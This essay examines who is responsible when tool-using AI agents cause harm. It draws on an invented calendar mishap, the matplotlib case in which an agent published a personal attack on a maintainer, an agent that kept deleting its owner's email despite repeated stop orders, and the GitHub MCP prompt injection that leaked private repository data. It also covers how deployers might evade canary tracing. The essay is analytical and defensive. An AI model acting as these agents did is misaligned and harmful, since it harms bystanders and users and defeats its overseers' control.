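# Distributed responsibility in AI systems that use tools

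## From a user's request to an action: stages, parties and kinds of responsibility

Responsibility is distributed when several people or organisations each control part of what a system does and none controls the whole outcome. Investigators of air crashes and faulty medical machines are familiar with this problem. It now arises with language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because companies have begun to connect these models to other software. A model with access to a calendar, a mailbox or a company database can change its contents. When such a change does harm, the person who made the request, the company that trained the model, the organisation that deployed it and the firm whose software made the change can each blame another.

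A model that works this way is usually an agent, meaning that it runs in a loop with tools and can take several actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. Four parties are involved in what it does. The user is the person whose request or standing instruction the agent carries out. The developer trains the model. The deployer, which may be a large company or one person, starts the agent and gives it tools and permissions. The tool provider builds or runs the service that executes the agent's requests. One organisation can hold several of these roles.

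In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) write that in the early 2020s it was reasonable to build accountability (the duty to explain what happened and to bear consequences for it) around the team that developed an application. They now spread it along a supply chain of model developers, application developers and users, each answering for their own contribution. Tools lengthen that chain, since the service that deletes a file or sends an email often belongs to another company.

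### How a tool call works

A language model can write an email but cannot send one by itself. To let it send one, the deployer's application gives the model the user's request and a list of tools. Each entry contains the tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema specifying the inputs it accepts (for an email tool, perhaps a recipient, a subject and a body). The model may answer in prose or emit a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its inputs. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own". Other software carries out the call and returns the result to the conversation as text for the model to read.

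The application repeats this for as long as the model keeps emitting calls. On each round it sends back the original messages, the model's call and the tool's result, and the model produces either another call or a final answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence with an example in which a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model emits a call to a tool named get_weather with Paris as the location. The application looks up the weather and returns a temperature of 25, and the model then writes that it is 25 degrees in Paris today. By default the model determines whether to call a tool and which one, but a deployer can force a particular call or limit the choice to a few of the tools.

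The model never sees the code behind a tool, only the tool's description before the call and the result afterwards. If the description is misleading or the result is vague, the model has no other information to rely on unless another tool can check. The deployer's application usually runs the code or passes the call to an outside service. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, which makes the developer the tool provider as well. In that case, the model may search several times before the application receives any response.

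Many tools work on somebody's account, so the application sends a credential with the call. A credential is a password, key or token that proves an identity to the tool and carries that identity's permissions. A permission is a rule that lets a given identity make a given kind of call, such as reading a calendar or deleting events from it. The tool checks only whether the permissions allow the call, and they cannot show whether anybody wanted a particular event deleted.

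### Who writes the descriptions

Many applications now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). A tool provider runs an MCP server, a program that supplies a list of tool names, descriptions and schemas on request, and the application passes the list to the model. By July 2026, programmers were downloading the protocol's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, the Model Context Protocol team reported (2026).

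A company that wants models to use its tool also writes the description that models use to choose between tools. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two copies of the same tool. To one copy's description, they added a sentence that praised the function as the most effective for its purpose and urged models to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy correctly more than seven times as often as the unedited one.

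Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested two small OpenAI models and found that adding praise with no checkable content to a tool's description raised the tool's share of the picks by about 43 percentage points. In one test, the request was to book a meeting for 40 attendees, and one of the two tools could handle only five. The smaller model chose that tool in 5% of trials when its description was neutral and in 35% when the description contained praise. The larger model never chose it.

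The name of a single field can affect which tool a model chooses. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) gave five models pairs of email tools that differed only in the name of the recipient field. When the field was named "to" in one tool, the models chose the other tool 1 to 10% of the time if its field was named "recipient_id" and 35 to 51% of the time if it was named "receiver". The name "recipient_id" probably did worse because it suggests an internal identifier rather than an email address.

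These experiments mostly compare near-equivalent options, so they show little more than that wording influences close choices. When a request in Li and colleagues' tests called for sending a copy to a second person, and only one tool had a field for it, all five models chose that tool. None of the three teams tested a choice between two different actions, such as cancelling a meeting and moving it. Wording probably influences those choices too, but that is an inference from their results.

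Providers can also label a tool, for instance as read-only or destructive. An application might run a read-only tool immediately but ask the user before running a destructive one. In a March post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the protocol's maintainers treat these labels as hints, because a dishonest provider can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and each application decides how, or whether, to ask. The July version makes it easier for a tool to pause during a call and request confirmation. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this before running queries that would delete data.

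### One request through five stages

An agent turns a request into an action in five stages: user intent, interpretation, tool selection, tool execution and synthesis. In an invented example, Dana works for a consultancy that has given its staff an agent, which makes the consultancy the deployer. An AI developer provides the model, and a software company provides the calendar and email tools.

Dana has a hospital appointment on Thursday, and her intent is to have the afternoon free. She types "clear my Thursday afternoon". She doesn't say that her three o'clock contract review with a client should move to another day, because she takes that for granted.

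At the interpretation stage, the agent has read her calendar and found the client meeting and an internal catch-up. "Clear" could mean cancel or move, and either would leave the afternoon empty. The model treats an empty afternoon as the whole goal, whereas a good human assistant would know not to simply cancel on a client, or would ask.

During tool selection, the model turns that reading of the request into tool calls. The calendar company offers one tool for deleting events and another for rescheduling them. It recently reworded the deletion tool's description to advertise it as the quickest way to free up a calendar. The model outputs two calls to the deletion tool, one for each meeting.

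The next stage is execution, in which nothing malfunctions. The calendar service checks the credential, finds that Dana is allowed to delete events from her own calendar, deletes both and sends cancellation notices to all the guests. The agent uses the email tool to send the client a polite note of regret.

In the synthesis stage, the model turns the tool results into an answer for the user. Dana reads that her Thursday afternoon is clear and that the agent has let everyone know. Both statements are true, but she doesn't learn what happened until Friday, when the client calls to ask why she has dropped the contract review.

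| Stage | Decision | Who controls it | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| User intent | What to ask for, and how much to spell out | The user | The words of the request, without the assumptions behind them |
| Interpretation | Whether "clear" means cancel or move | The developer, through training; the deployer, through standing instructions to the model | Sometimes the model's written reasoning; often only the calls that follow |
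| Tool selection | Which tool to call, with which inputs | The developer, through training; the deployer, through the list of tools; the tool provider, through the descriptions | The tool call, with an identifier, the tool's name and its inputs |
| Tool execution | Whether the credential permits the call, and what the software then does | The tool provider, within permissions that the user or deployer has granted | The result in the conversation, and the tool provider's own log |
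| Synthesis | What to tell the user and what to leave out | The developer, through training; the deployer, through standing instructions | The final message |

The records are better for the middle of the process than for the start, and no log contains what Dana meant by her request. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, each tool call carries a unique identifier that the application uses to match it to its result, so anyone who holds the full conversation can establish what the agent requested and what came back. That conversation may not have been kept, however, because the Model Context Protocol specification only recommends that applications log their tool use. The calendar company has less information. In the current version of the protocol, each request carries the name of the application that sent it, so the company's log might show that an agent, rather than Dana herself,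 deleted the event, but it would not contain what she typed.

### When an answer becomes an action

If Dana had put the same request to a chatbot without tools, it would have given her a list of steps to carry out herself. Granados describes the user in this position as the model's hands. Dana would have stopped when she reached the line about cancelling the contract review.

*When the Machine Starts to Act*, an essay that introduces a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*, is about the loss of that pause between knowing and doing, when a person can still ask whether to act at all. Its author, a computer scientist, locates responsibility in the pause and proposes four criteria for when a system's output has stopped being advice: the system can change something outside itself, it chooses the means instead of just following a precise instruction, the consequences are hard to undo, and the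 action matters for people, their rights, their resources or their trust. Dana's agent plainly meets the first two. It meets the third only in part, because she can restore a calendar entry in seconds but cannot take back a notice the client has read. The fourth also applies, though the stakes for the client are modest.

Having a person carry out the advice doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught, though. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) discusses clinicians who use software that recommends treatments, in a profession whose wider culture encourages deference to it. Such a clinician may carry out a wrong recommendation and then bear all the liability for it. The pause before a person acts helps most when the error would be obvious to that person, as it would have been to Dana. Removing the pause also removes an easy answer to the question of who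 did it, because if Dana had pressed delete herself, hardly anyone would have looked beyond her.

### Four senses of responsibility

The question "Who is responsible for the lost meeting?" has at least four meanings. To separate them, Porter and colleagues adapt distinctions made by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

One kind is causal responsibility, which means being a cause of an outcome, though not necessarily the main one. Porter and colleagues adopt a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Here, the set includes Dana's terse request, the model's reading of "clear", the absence of a confirmation prompt and, if it changed the model's choice, the calendar company's new wording. If any of these had been missing, the rest of the set would not have produced the cancellation. The model is therefore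 a cause by this test. Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can cause things and have tasks, but they hold that it cannot have duties, deserve blame or owe money, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act differently.

Role-responsibility covers the duties that come with a position. Dana looks after this client, so it is her job to call them and find another date, whoever caused the trouble. The consultancy's IT administrator has duties too. If the company's rules require a confirmation prompt before the agent cancels any event with outside guests, and the administrator switched the prompt off because colleagues found it annoying, the administrator would have failed in one of those duties.

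Blame requires more than either. Porter and colleagues hold that a person deserves blame only if she was a cause of the outcome, could have acted otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care. The administrator meets every condition. Dana probably does not, at least if the agent had moved her meetings the last four times she used the same phrase. The calendar company is harder to judge. It could not have known about Dana's client, but it wrote advertising for models to read, so it can hardly claim that it never expected them to act on it.

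Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty, and it can arise independently of other kinds of responsibility. If the consultancy's contract promises the client a fee for any meeting cancelled at short notice, the consultancy owes the fee even though its directors knew nothing about the cancellation. A contract generally binds only its parties, so the client could not claim that fee from the developer or the calendar company. A claim against either would need another ground, such as negligence or the law on defective products.

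The literature is a little unclear on whether liability requires causation. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, but Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), much the same team, note in *What's my role?* that the law can hold someone vicariously responsible without any causal contribution, as when an employer pays for an employee's wrong. The two statements are compatible if liability requires that someone's wrong caused the harm, but not that the wrongdoer is the one who pays.

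In this version of the story, the calendar company helped cause the damage, Dana has to repair it, the administrator deserves the blame and the consultancy pays. Small changes to the facts would shift all of these responsibilities. If the administrator had left the prompt on and Dana had dismissed it without reading it, much of the blame would seem to be hers.

That conclusion would be somewhat doubtful if the prompt appeared forty times a day. Researchers call the nearest human operator a "moral crumple zone" when that person absorbs the blame for a wider failure, and a "liability sink" when they absorb the legal liability. Porter and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures at Uber. Percy and d'Avila Garcez argue that human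 checks on AI in general work only when the person can intervene meaningfully.

### Many hands and responsibility gaps

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. The political scientist Dennis Thompson introduced it in 1980, in an article on the moral responsibility of public officials, and in 1996 Helen Nissenbaum counted it among four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts a classic case in computing, the Therac-25. This radiation machine massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s through a combination of software errors, inadequate testing, bad interface design and poor follow-up of accident reports.

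A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the conditions for being held responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that such a gap grows as computers become more complex, because the less people can control or intervene in a machine's behaviour, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. Philosophers disagree about whether these gaps exist.

Dana's case is one of many hands, but it is tractable because an investigator who finds the disabled prompt can identify somebody to blame. With a few changes, it might be a responsibility gap. If no rule had required a prompt, the administrator had followed good practice, the developer had tested the model on ambiguous requests, and the calendar company's wording had been plain, each of them would have a decent excuse, and so would Dana. The consultancy would still owe the client its fee, because that debt comes from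 a promise and does not depend on anyone's fault.

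## An agent whose owner was unknown: the matplotlib case

Dana had asked for something, but nobody had given the agent in this case a particular task. In February 2026 it published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free and very widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. For most of a week, Shambaugh had no idea who was running the agent. It went by the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects an AI model to outside services. It had its own account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and review each other's changes.

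### The rejection and the attack

Shambaugh had found a small way to make matplotlib faster and wrote it up as a task for beginners. In his series of posts *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that this took longer than making the change himself would have. The agent submitted code for the task. According to its own log, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the code cut one operation from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the submission because matplotlib requires a human to take responsibility for every contribution, and teaching an agent would have defeated the purpose of a beginner's task. The maintainers later decided that the speedup depended too much on the computer running the code to be worth accepting from anyone.

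The agent then searched Shambaugh's record and found that he had merged speed improvements of his own, including one of 25%, less than the 36% the agent had measured for its submission. It wrote a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy, prejudice and insecurity, published it on its website and linked to it under the closed submission. According to Rathbun's log, the whole sequence took two hours. The log also lists "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons learned. An apology appeared on the agent's site the same day, 11 February, but it didn't undo much. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post.

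### What the deployer had asked for

About six days later the deployer came forward anonymously. The statement, which Shambaugh quotes at length, describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent was to find bugs in open-source projects, fix them and submit the fixes. It scheduled its own reminders to check GitHub for mentions and reply to them. It also kept a blog so that the deployer could read about its work without exchanging messages with it. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the deployer usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

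The deployer denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. (One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but it stands between two denials and has almost certainly lost a "not".)

OpenClaw stores an agent's personality in a plain text file called SOUL.md, which the model reads at the start of each session. Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, to push back and not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. The section headed "The Only Real Rule" included "Don't be an asshole" and a ban on leaking private material.

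Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent posted the attack without direction, 20% that the deployer ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. His best evidence is the GitHub record, which shows 59 hours of activity at regular intervals, day and night, with the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that a program was doing the work, but weaker evidence that nobody steered it, because one short message from the deployer would leave no trace on GitHub. The deployer has since deleted the virtual machine the agent ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026), so a better record may no longer exist.

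### Intent without a task

An investigator of Dana's lost meeting could start from her words and argue about what "clear" meant. Here the user and the deployer were the same person, who never requested this code change or a reply to its rejection. The agent had a standing instruction instead, which expresses an intent about a kind of conduct and applies to situations its writer has not yet thought of. Someone who writes "you respond, dont ask me" wants a reply to go out and is content to leave the wording to the agent. So even if it is true that the owner never asked for that particular reply, this settles very little about their responsibility for it.

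The personality file doesn't settle it either. An agent told to push back when humans intimidate it could treat a rejection as intimidation, in which case the post attacking the maintainer looks like a fairly literal application of the file. But the post also broke the file's "only real rule" on almost any reading. The deployer left the model to decide which line mattered more, so part of the failure belongs to the interpretation stage.

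It is also unclear whose instructions these were. OpenClaw's default file includes a line telling the agent, "This file is yours to evolve," and the deployer wrote that Rathbun had rewritten the file over time. The deployer did not know when the lines about standing firm and championing free speech were added. Shambaugh suspects that a person and the agent each wrote some of the lines, since some contain human spelling mistakes and others read like a model's prose. If the agent added the combative lines, the file is a poor record of what the deployer wanted, whereas Dana's request stayed as she had typed it.

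None of this excuses the deployer. Foreseeability is the hardest of Porter and colleagues' conditions for blame to apply here. Theahura, who writes the newsletter *Tech Things*, calls the configuration "very tame" and notes that nothing in it told the agent to be malicious. Few people would have predicted a researched personal attack from that file. A rude public reply was much easier to predict, since the agent had that personality, a blog and orders not to check first. Once the agent reported the angry reaction, the deployer could no longer claim that the harm was unforeseeable. The deployer answered, "you should act more professional", and left the agent running for six more days.

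In a comment that Shambaugh reproduces, the agent's account offered the defence that a boss can warn or dismiss a subordinate, whereas the person behind an agent can do little beyond adding a note to its prompt. This is wrong. The deployer could have required approval before anything went online, withdrawn the credential for the website or switched the agent off, and eventually did switch it off.

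### A rule without a name

GitHub's terms already allowed automated accounts only if the account holder took responsibility for what the accounts did, a spokesperson told The Register (*AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request*, 2026). The holder must supply a valid email address, but the terms do not specify whether the holder has to answer messages sent to it. The Register wrote to the address linked to Rathbun's account and had received no reply when it published. Laws that stop a defendant from arguing that an AI acted alone would not have helped Shambaugh at this point, because he had nobody to name as a defendant.

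Shambaugh was wronged a second time that week, when the news site Ars Technica covered the attack using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. The reporter apologised and took responsibility, and the site retracted the article. Shambaugh describes this as the system working, since readers knew whom to be angry with. The agent's deployer, by contrast, remained anonymous and offered only a conditional apology ("If this 'experiment' personally harmed you"), which The Decoder quotes in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the deployer as unknown and the underlying model as unidentified.

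### Tracing an agent through its model

Most capable agents run on models that a vendor hosts, and the vendor (often the developer) records each call to the model against a customer's account. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) build a tracing method on these records. The victim sees what the agent does in the outside world and the vendor sees the account behind it, but neither sees both. A planted marker, which they call a canary, can connect the agent's actions to the account.

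In their protocol, an authority such as the police or a platform's abuse team acts for the victim. It first places a marker where the agent will read it. Rathbun checked GitHub for mentions, so a reply containing an invented reference code like RMA-7T4Q19 would have worked as the marker. The authority notes when the agent reads the reply, then sends the code and a narrow time window to each participating vendor. The vendors search their logs for that window. Rathbun's deployer switched between models from several companies so that none would see everything, but the company whose model processed the reply would still have the code in its logs. That company can either warn or suspend the account holder, or return a ranked list of matching sessions and accounts to the authority for investigation.

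An exact code can be lost when an agent summarises a page before the model sees it, or when a deployer who wants to hide has a second program paraphrase everything that comes in. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues use semantic canaries, which are properties of the content such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. Each property is common on its own, so the authority secretly draws *k* properties from a list of *n*, and the vendor reports sessions that show at least *m* of the *k*.

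With a list of 30, a draw of five and a threshold of four, a deployer can escape by removing two of the five (*k* − *m* + 1), but doesn't know which five were drawn. To be certain of escape, the deployer must remove 27 of the 30 (*n* − *m* + 1) from everything the agent reads. The method favours properties that the agent needs for its work. A scam agent, for example, will be less effective if it cannot tell whether its victim is frightened or suspicious.

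The threshold also determines how many innocent accounts the search flags. Suppose each property occurs in a tenth of ordinary conversations, independently of the others. About one in 2,200 unrelated sessions would then show four or more of the five properties, so a window with 10,000 active sessions would produce four or five false matches. Requiring all five would reduce that to one false match in every ten such searches, but the deployer could then avoid a match by removing a single property.

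Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings. For agents that converse with people, they generated 200,000 synthetic conversations and planted three, five or nine properties from a list of 30. For agents that read the web, they marked 10,000 real pages and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked ones. They also ran the marked pages through common text-extraction tools to see which codes survived. For hacking agents, they used a purpose-built agent that attempted fifteen security puzzles, and they placed markers in the files and server responses it had to read.

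They report near-perfect detection for exact codes when the deployer isn't trying to hide, and they found that the semantic markers remained detectable after an adversary rewrote the content. These laboratory results are encouraging, but the comparison for the hacking agent used only 300 unmarked sessions. Even if none of those 300 produced a false match, the true false-match rate could still be about 1%, or 100 innocent sessions in a window of 10,000.

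Rathbun would have been a fairly easy target, since it kept running for days and its deployer apparently did nothing to filter what it read. But once the story spread, other people's agents and chatbots were probably reading the same public GitHub thread, so a code planted there would have appeared in their sessions too. The authority would have needed to use a narrow time window or plant the code on a page that only Rathbun was likely to visit.

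The method cannot trace an agent whose model runs on its owner's machine, because no vendor holds a log. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case, arguing that even malicious deployers prefer hosted models, which are more capable and easier to run. That argument is reasonable for now, but Shambaugh expects open models to keep improving. The missing log is also why he worries about people running them on personal computers.

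### Identifiers and registration

The alternative is to establish who owns an agent before it does anything. Shambaugh wants rules on identifying AI and tracing agents to their owners, and he wants platforms to be required to enforce them. *Tech Things* would have model providers verify who their customers are, as banks do under "know your customer" rules, although its author admits to some libertarian unease about the idea. Unlike tracing, an identifier attached to a GitHub account works wherever the model runs.

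A register of agents would also be a register of the people behind them, and people have good reasons to publish software or opinions anonymously. It might also miss the worst offenders, who would lie or stay off it. The usual reply to the privacy objection is that a platform could show only a number and keep the owner's identity sealed until someone with a legitimate complaint obtains it through legal process.

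Tracing goes further in this direction, because it requires no advance registration and the vendor searches its logs without showing unrelated sessions to the authority. It still creates a power to unmask people, which Chocron and colleagues would give to platform abuse teams and infrastructure companies as well as to the police. They would require vendors to authenticate, limit and record requests. Whether these safeguards are enough depends on what counts as a legitimate request, which is more a legal question than an engineering one.

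Registration would do little against a determined harasser, who could stay off the register, but it could work well with careless people. Rathbun's deployer seems to have been careless, and the agent might have been stopped within a day if there had been a verified contact address.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have proposed sorting AI systems by ownership and by how much risk they pose. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes their "canine agentic framework", which borrows from medieval English law on animals.

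| | Someone can be held accountable | Nobody can be held accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot. The owner corrects mistakes and compensates people | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified. Largely tolerated |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: software that ranks emergency patients. Closer regulation, with a liable owner | Wolf: a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents. Medieval law had wolves killed |

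Rathbun is hard to classify. Its risk was on the lower side, since damage to one programmer's reputation is much less serious than an error in an emergency room. It was a Pomeranian in the sense that it had an owner, who could instruct it and eventually deleted it. But nobody outside could identify that owner, so for Shambaugh it was a fox, and tolerating foxes would have left him with no remedy. It would also reward deployers for staying anonymous, because they could avoid liability by hiding. The scheme needs a category for strays, meaning agents whose owners exist but don't identify themselves, and the sensible policy for a stray is to find the owner.

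## When a model takes someone else's text as an instruction: the GitHub case

Rathbun's deployer had told the agent not to ask first, but Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, had told hers to ask, and it still deleted her email in February 2026. In posts that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says she asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent began trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. She ordered it to stop three times in three minutes from her phone, but it kept going, so she ran to the computer that hosted it.

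Yue blamed compaction, in which agent software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary because a model can process only so much text at once. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same workflow had run for weeks in a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary dropped her instruction. This explanation fits the difference between the two inboxes, but it is her own diagnosis and is incomplete, because losing an old instruction does not explain why the agent carried on after three new ones. She had also removed every "be proactive" line she could find from the agent's files. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she may have missed something and hasn't worked that part out.

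Yue's agent lost an instruction from its owner. An agent can also pick one up from a stranger.

### The GitHub demonstration

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that a model will read so that the model treats the text as an instruction. The attacker needs access only to that material, such as a web page or an email, and not to the agent itself.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how two researchers at the security company got a model to treat their text as an instruction, using GitHub's own MCP server. Anyone can open an issue (a bug report or request) on a public GitHub repository. The researchers connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, to an account with several private code repositories and a public one that held a simple Pac-Man game. They then opened an issue on the public repository, asking for information about the game's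 author.

Acting as the user, they told Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, opened the user's private repositories and copied what it found into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the game's public repository. Anyone could then read the names of the user's private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The heise online article *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the researchers exploited no bug in the server, which reached the private repositories because it works through the user's account. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Invariant Labs sells software that detects such attacks, so it had an interest in calling this one critical, but it did publish the agent's full trace.

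### Permitted calls in a harmful combination

The agent read an issue on a public page, read files that belonged to the user and opened a pull request on the user's own project. GitHub's permissions allowed each of these calls, and the user might have wanted any one of them by itself. Private data became public only because the calls were combined. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls this combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, treats harm from a combination of authorised actions as a feature that distinguishes attacks on agents from attacks on chatbots.

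A permission system that checks calls one at a time cannot reject a combination of calls, and there are too many combinations for a deployer to review in advance. An agent with 20 tools can make a sequence of five calls in 20⁵, or 3.2 million, ways. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each sequence, working 40 hours a week, would need more than four years. Two groups of tools on GitHub's server contain 27 tools in total, which gives 14.3 million five-call sequences.

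Even a finished review would miss this attack, because an agent fixing a bug also reads an issue, reads a file and opens a pull request, in that order. The harm depended on which repository the file came from and who had asked for it, which a list of tool names doesn't show.

Rules about data do better than lists of sequences. Invariant Labs recommends one that limits an agent to a single repository per session, which would have stopped the attack whatever order the calls came in. It would also stop honest work that spans two repositories. Least privilege would have helped as well, since a credential for the game alone could not have opened anything private. (Over-broad permissions also figured in an outage at Amazon that involved its Kiro agent.)

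### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described this kind of failure in his 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. His example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, on a machine that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

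Hardy's remedy was to require a customer who named a file to also give the compiler permission to write to it. The compiler would then use that permission instead of its own.

The attacker in the GitHub demonstration could not open the private repositories either. The agent could, because it held the user's credential, and GitHub checked only the credential. Unlike the agent, Hardy's compiler never treated a file name as a command. A language model receives the deployer's instructions, the user's request and every tool result as one stream of text. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give tool results less authority, but this training only creates a tendency, so a model can still treat a well-written issue as a request.

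Chu attributes every attack on tool execution in the survey to tool outputs entering the model's planning without any mark of how far to trust them. One person classified all 116 papers, so "every" may be a little strong, but the GitHub case does fit.

### What GitHub has changed

Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not solve the problem on its server alone, because the problem came from how an agent combined tools that each worked properly. GitHub has still made the attack harder. In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories and blocking those that contain passwords or other secrets. It acknowledged that this would not stop leaks of other data, which would include salaries. In December, GitHub (2025) added filters, on by default, that strip invisible characters and hidden markup from issues. These filters would not have removed the text in the demonstration,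 which was visible.

The December release also introduced Lockdown mode, which withholds from the model anything on a public repository written by someone without permission to change its code. This would have blocked the planted issue. However, users have to turn it on, and an agent in this mode can't read bug reports from the public, which are one of the main uses of issues.

Lockdown mode has also had early problems. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) reports a test on a repository where the tester was not a collaborator. The server refused to show an issue by someone who probably had the right to change the code. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) lists a flaw in versions up to 1.1.1. When several people shared a server, it checked access for all of them with the first person's credentials, so the safeguard itself came close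 to being a confused deputy.

A more promising change is to label data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes joint work in which GitHub's server labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. A policy then stops an agent that has read both untrusted and private content from posting publicly. This would block the last step of the demonstration but still let the agent work with only public or only private repositories.

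Users must opt in to the labels, which have no effect by themselves. A separate service enforces them, according to the package documentation on pkg.go.dev. GitHub's command-line assistant, Copilot CLI, has experimental enforcement for some of the server's tools, so deployers who use another application have to arrange their own enforcement.

### Who answers for the text

The person who planted the text is the easiest to blame. They helped cause the leak, could have refrained, intended the result and had no right to the data, which satisfies all of Porter and colleagues' conditions. But an attacker may be as hard to find as Rathbun's deployer was, and a victim who wants compensation will seek it from someone else.

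In the demonstration the user was also the deployer, since one person connected the server, supplied the credential and asked about the issues. The request was innocent. The broad credential and a habit of choosing "Always Allow" are easier to criticize, although in May 2025 few programmers would have foreseen that asking a model to read a bug report could make their salary public. Not knowing about the risk becomes a weaker excuse as more attacks are published.

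Anthropic developed both the model and Claude Desktop, so it was better placed than GitHub to know that models follow planted text and that people tire of confirming tool calls. GitHub supplied tools that worked as described, but it had not yet offered a way to hide or label text from strangers. Both companies therefore seem to bear some role-responsibility. Whether either deserves blame depends on what protection a competent company would have offered at the time, and there was hardly an established standard.

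Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a general rule for chains like this one, the "downstream principle", which holds that whoever receives an input decides whether to accept it and is therefore responsible for accepting it. He derives the rule from promise theory, an approach to systems of independent parts that grew out of his work on software for managing computers. The theory's premise is that nobody can make a promise on another's behalf.

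Burgess applies the principle to each link in the chain. The model is responsible for accepting a prompt and responding to it. The program that runs the model in a loop is responsible for acting on the response, however bad, and for accepting or rejecting what the tools return. A tool is responsible for the access it allows. The owner is ultimately responsible for the agent, and the end user has the final responsibility for using the whole chain.

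In the GitHub case, this makes the server responsible for permitting the calls and the agent responsible for accepting the issue. Software can't compensate anyone, so the responsibility falls on the agent's owner, who is the victim. The attacker, whose action started all this, is barely considered. That can't be right as an account of blame, because an accountant who pays a forged invoice has accepted it, and may have been careless, but the forger is still guilty of fraud.

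The principle also assumes that the receiver could refuse. On whether the model must respond, Burgess writes, "It doesn't have to", but a model that cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data cannot reliably refuse the right ones. He allows that evidence of negligence can shift the balance, and that it matters whether the programmers promised reasonable safeguards and kept to them. He expects most cases to end in a compromise among several parties. With those qualifications, the principle doesn't settle who is liable, but it does give decent grounds for putting a check where a system accepts a stranger's text.

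### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, puts its main check at that point. The model that makes the plan never reads malicious text, so CaMeL does not depend on a model's ability to recognise it.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design, which builds on an earlier proposal by Willison. A privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted material and extracts information from it, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. For the request in the GitHub demonstration, the plan might look like this:

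```
issues = list_issues("pacman")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these issues", issues)
show_user(summary)
```

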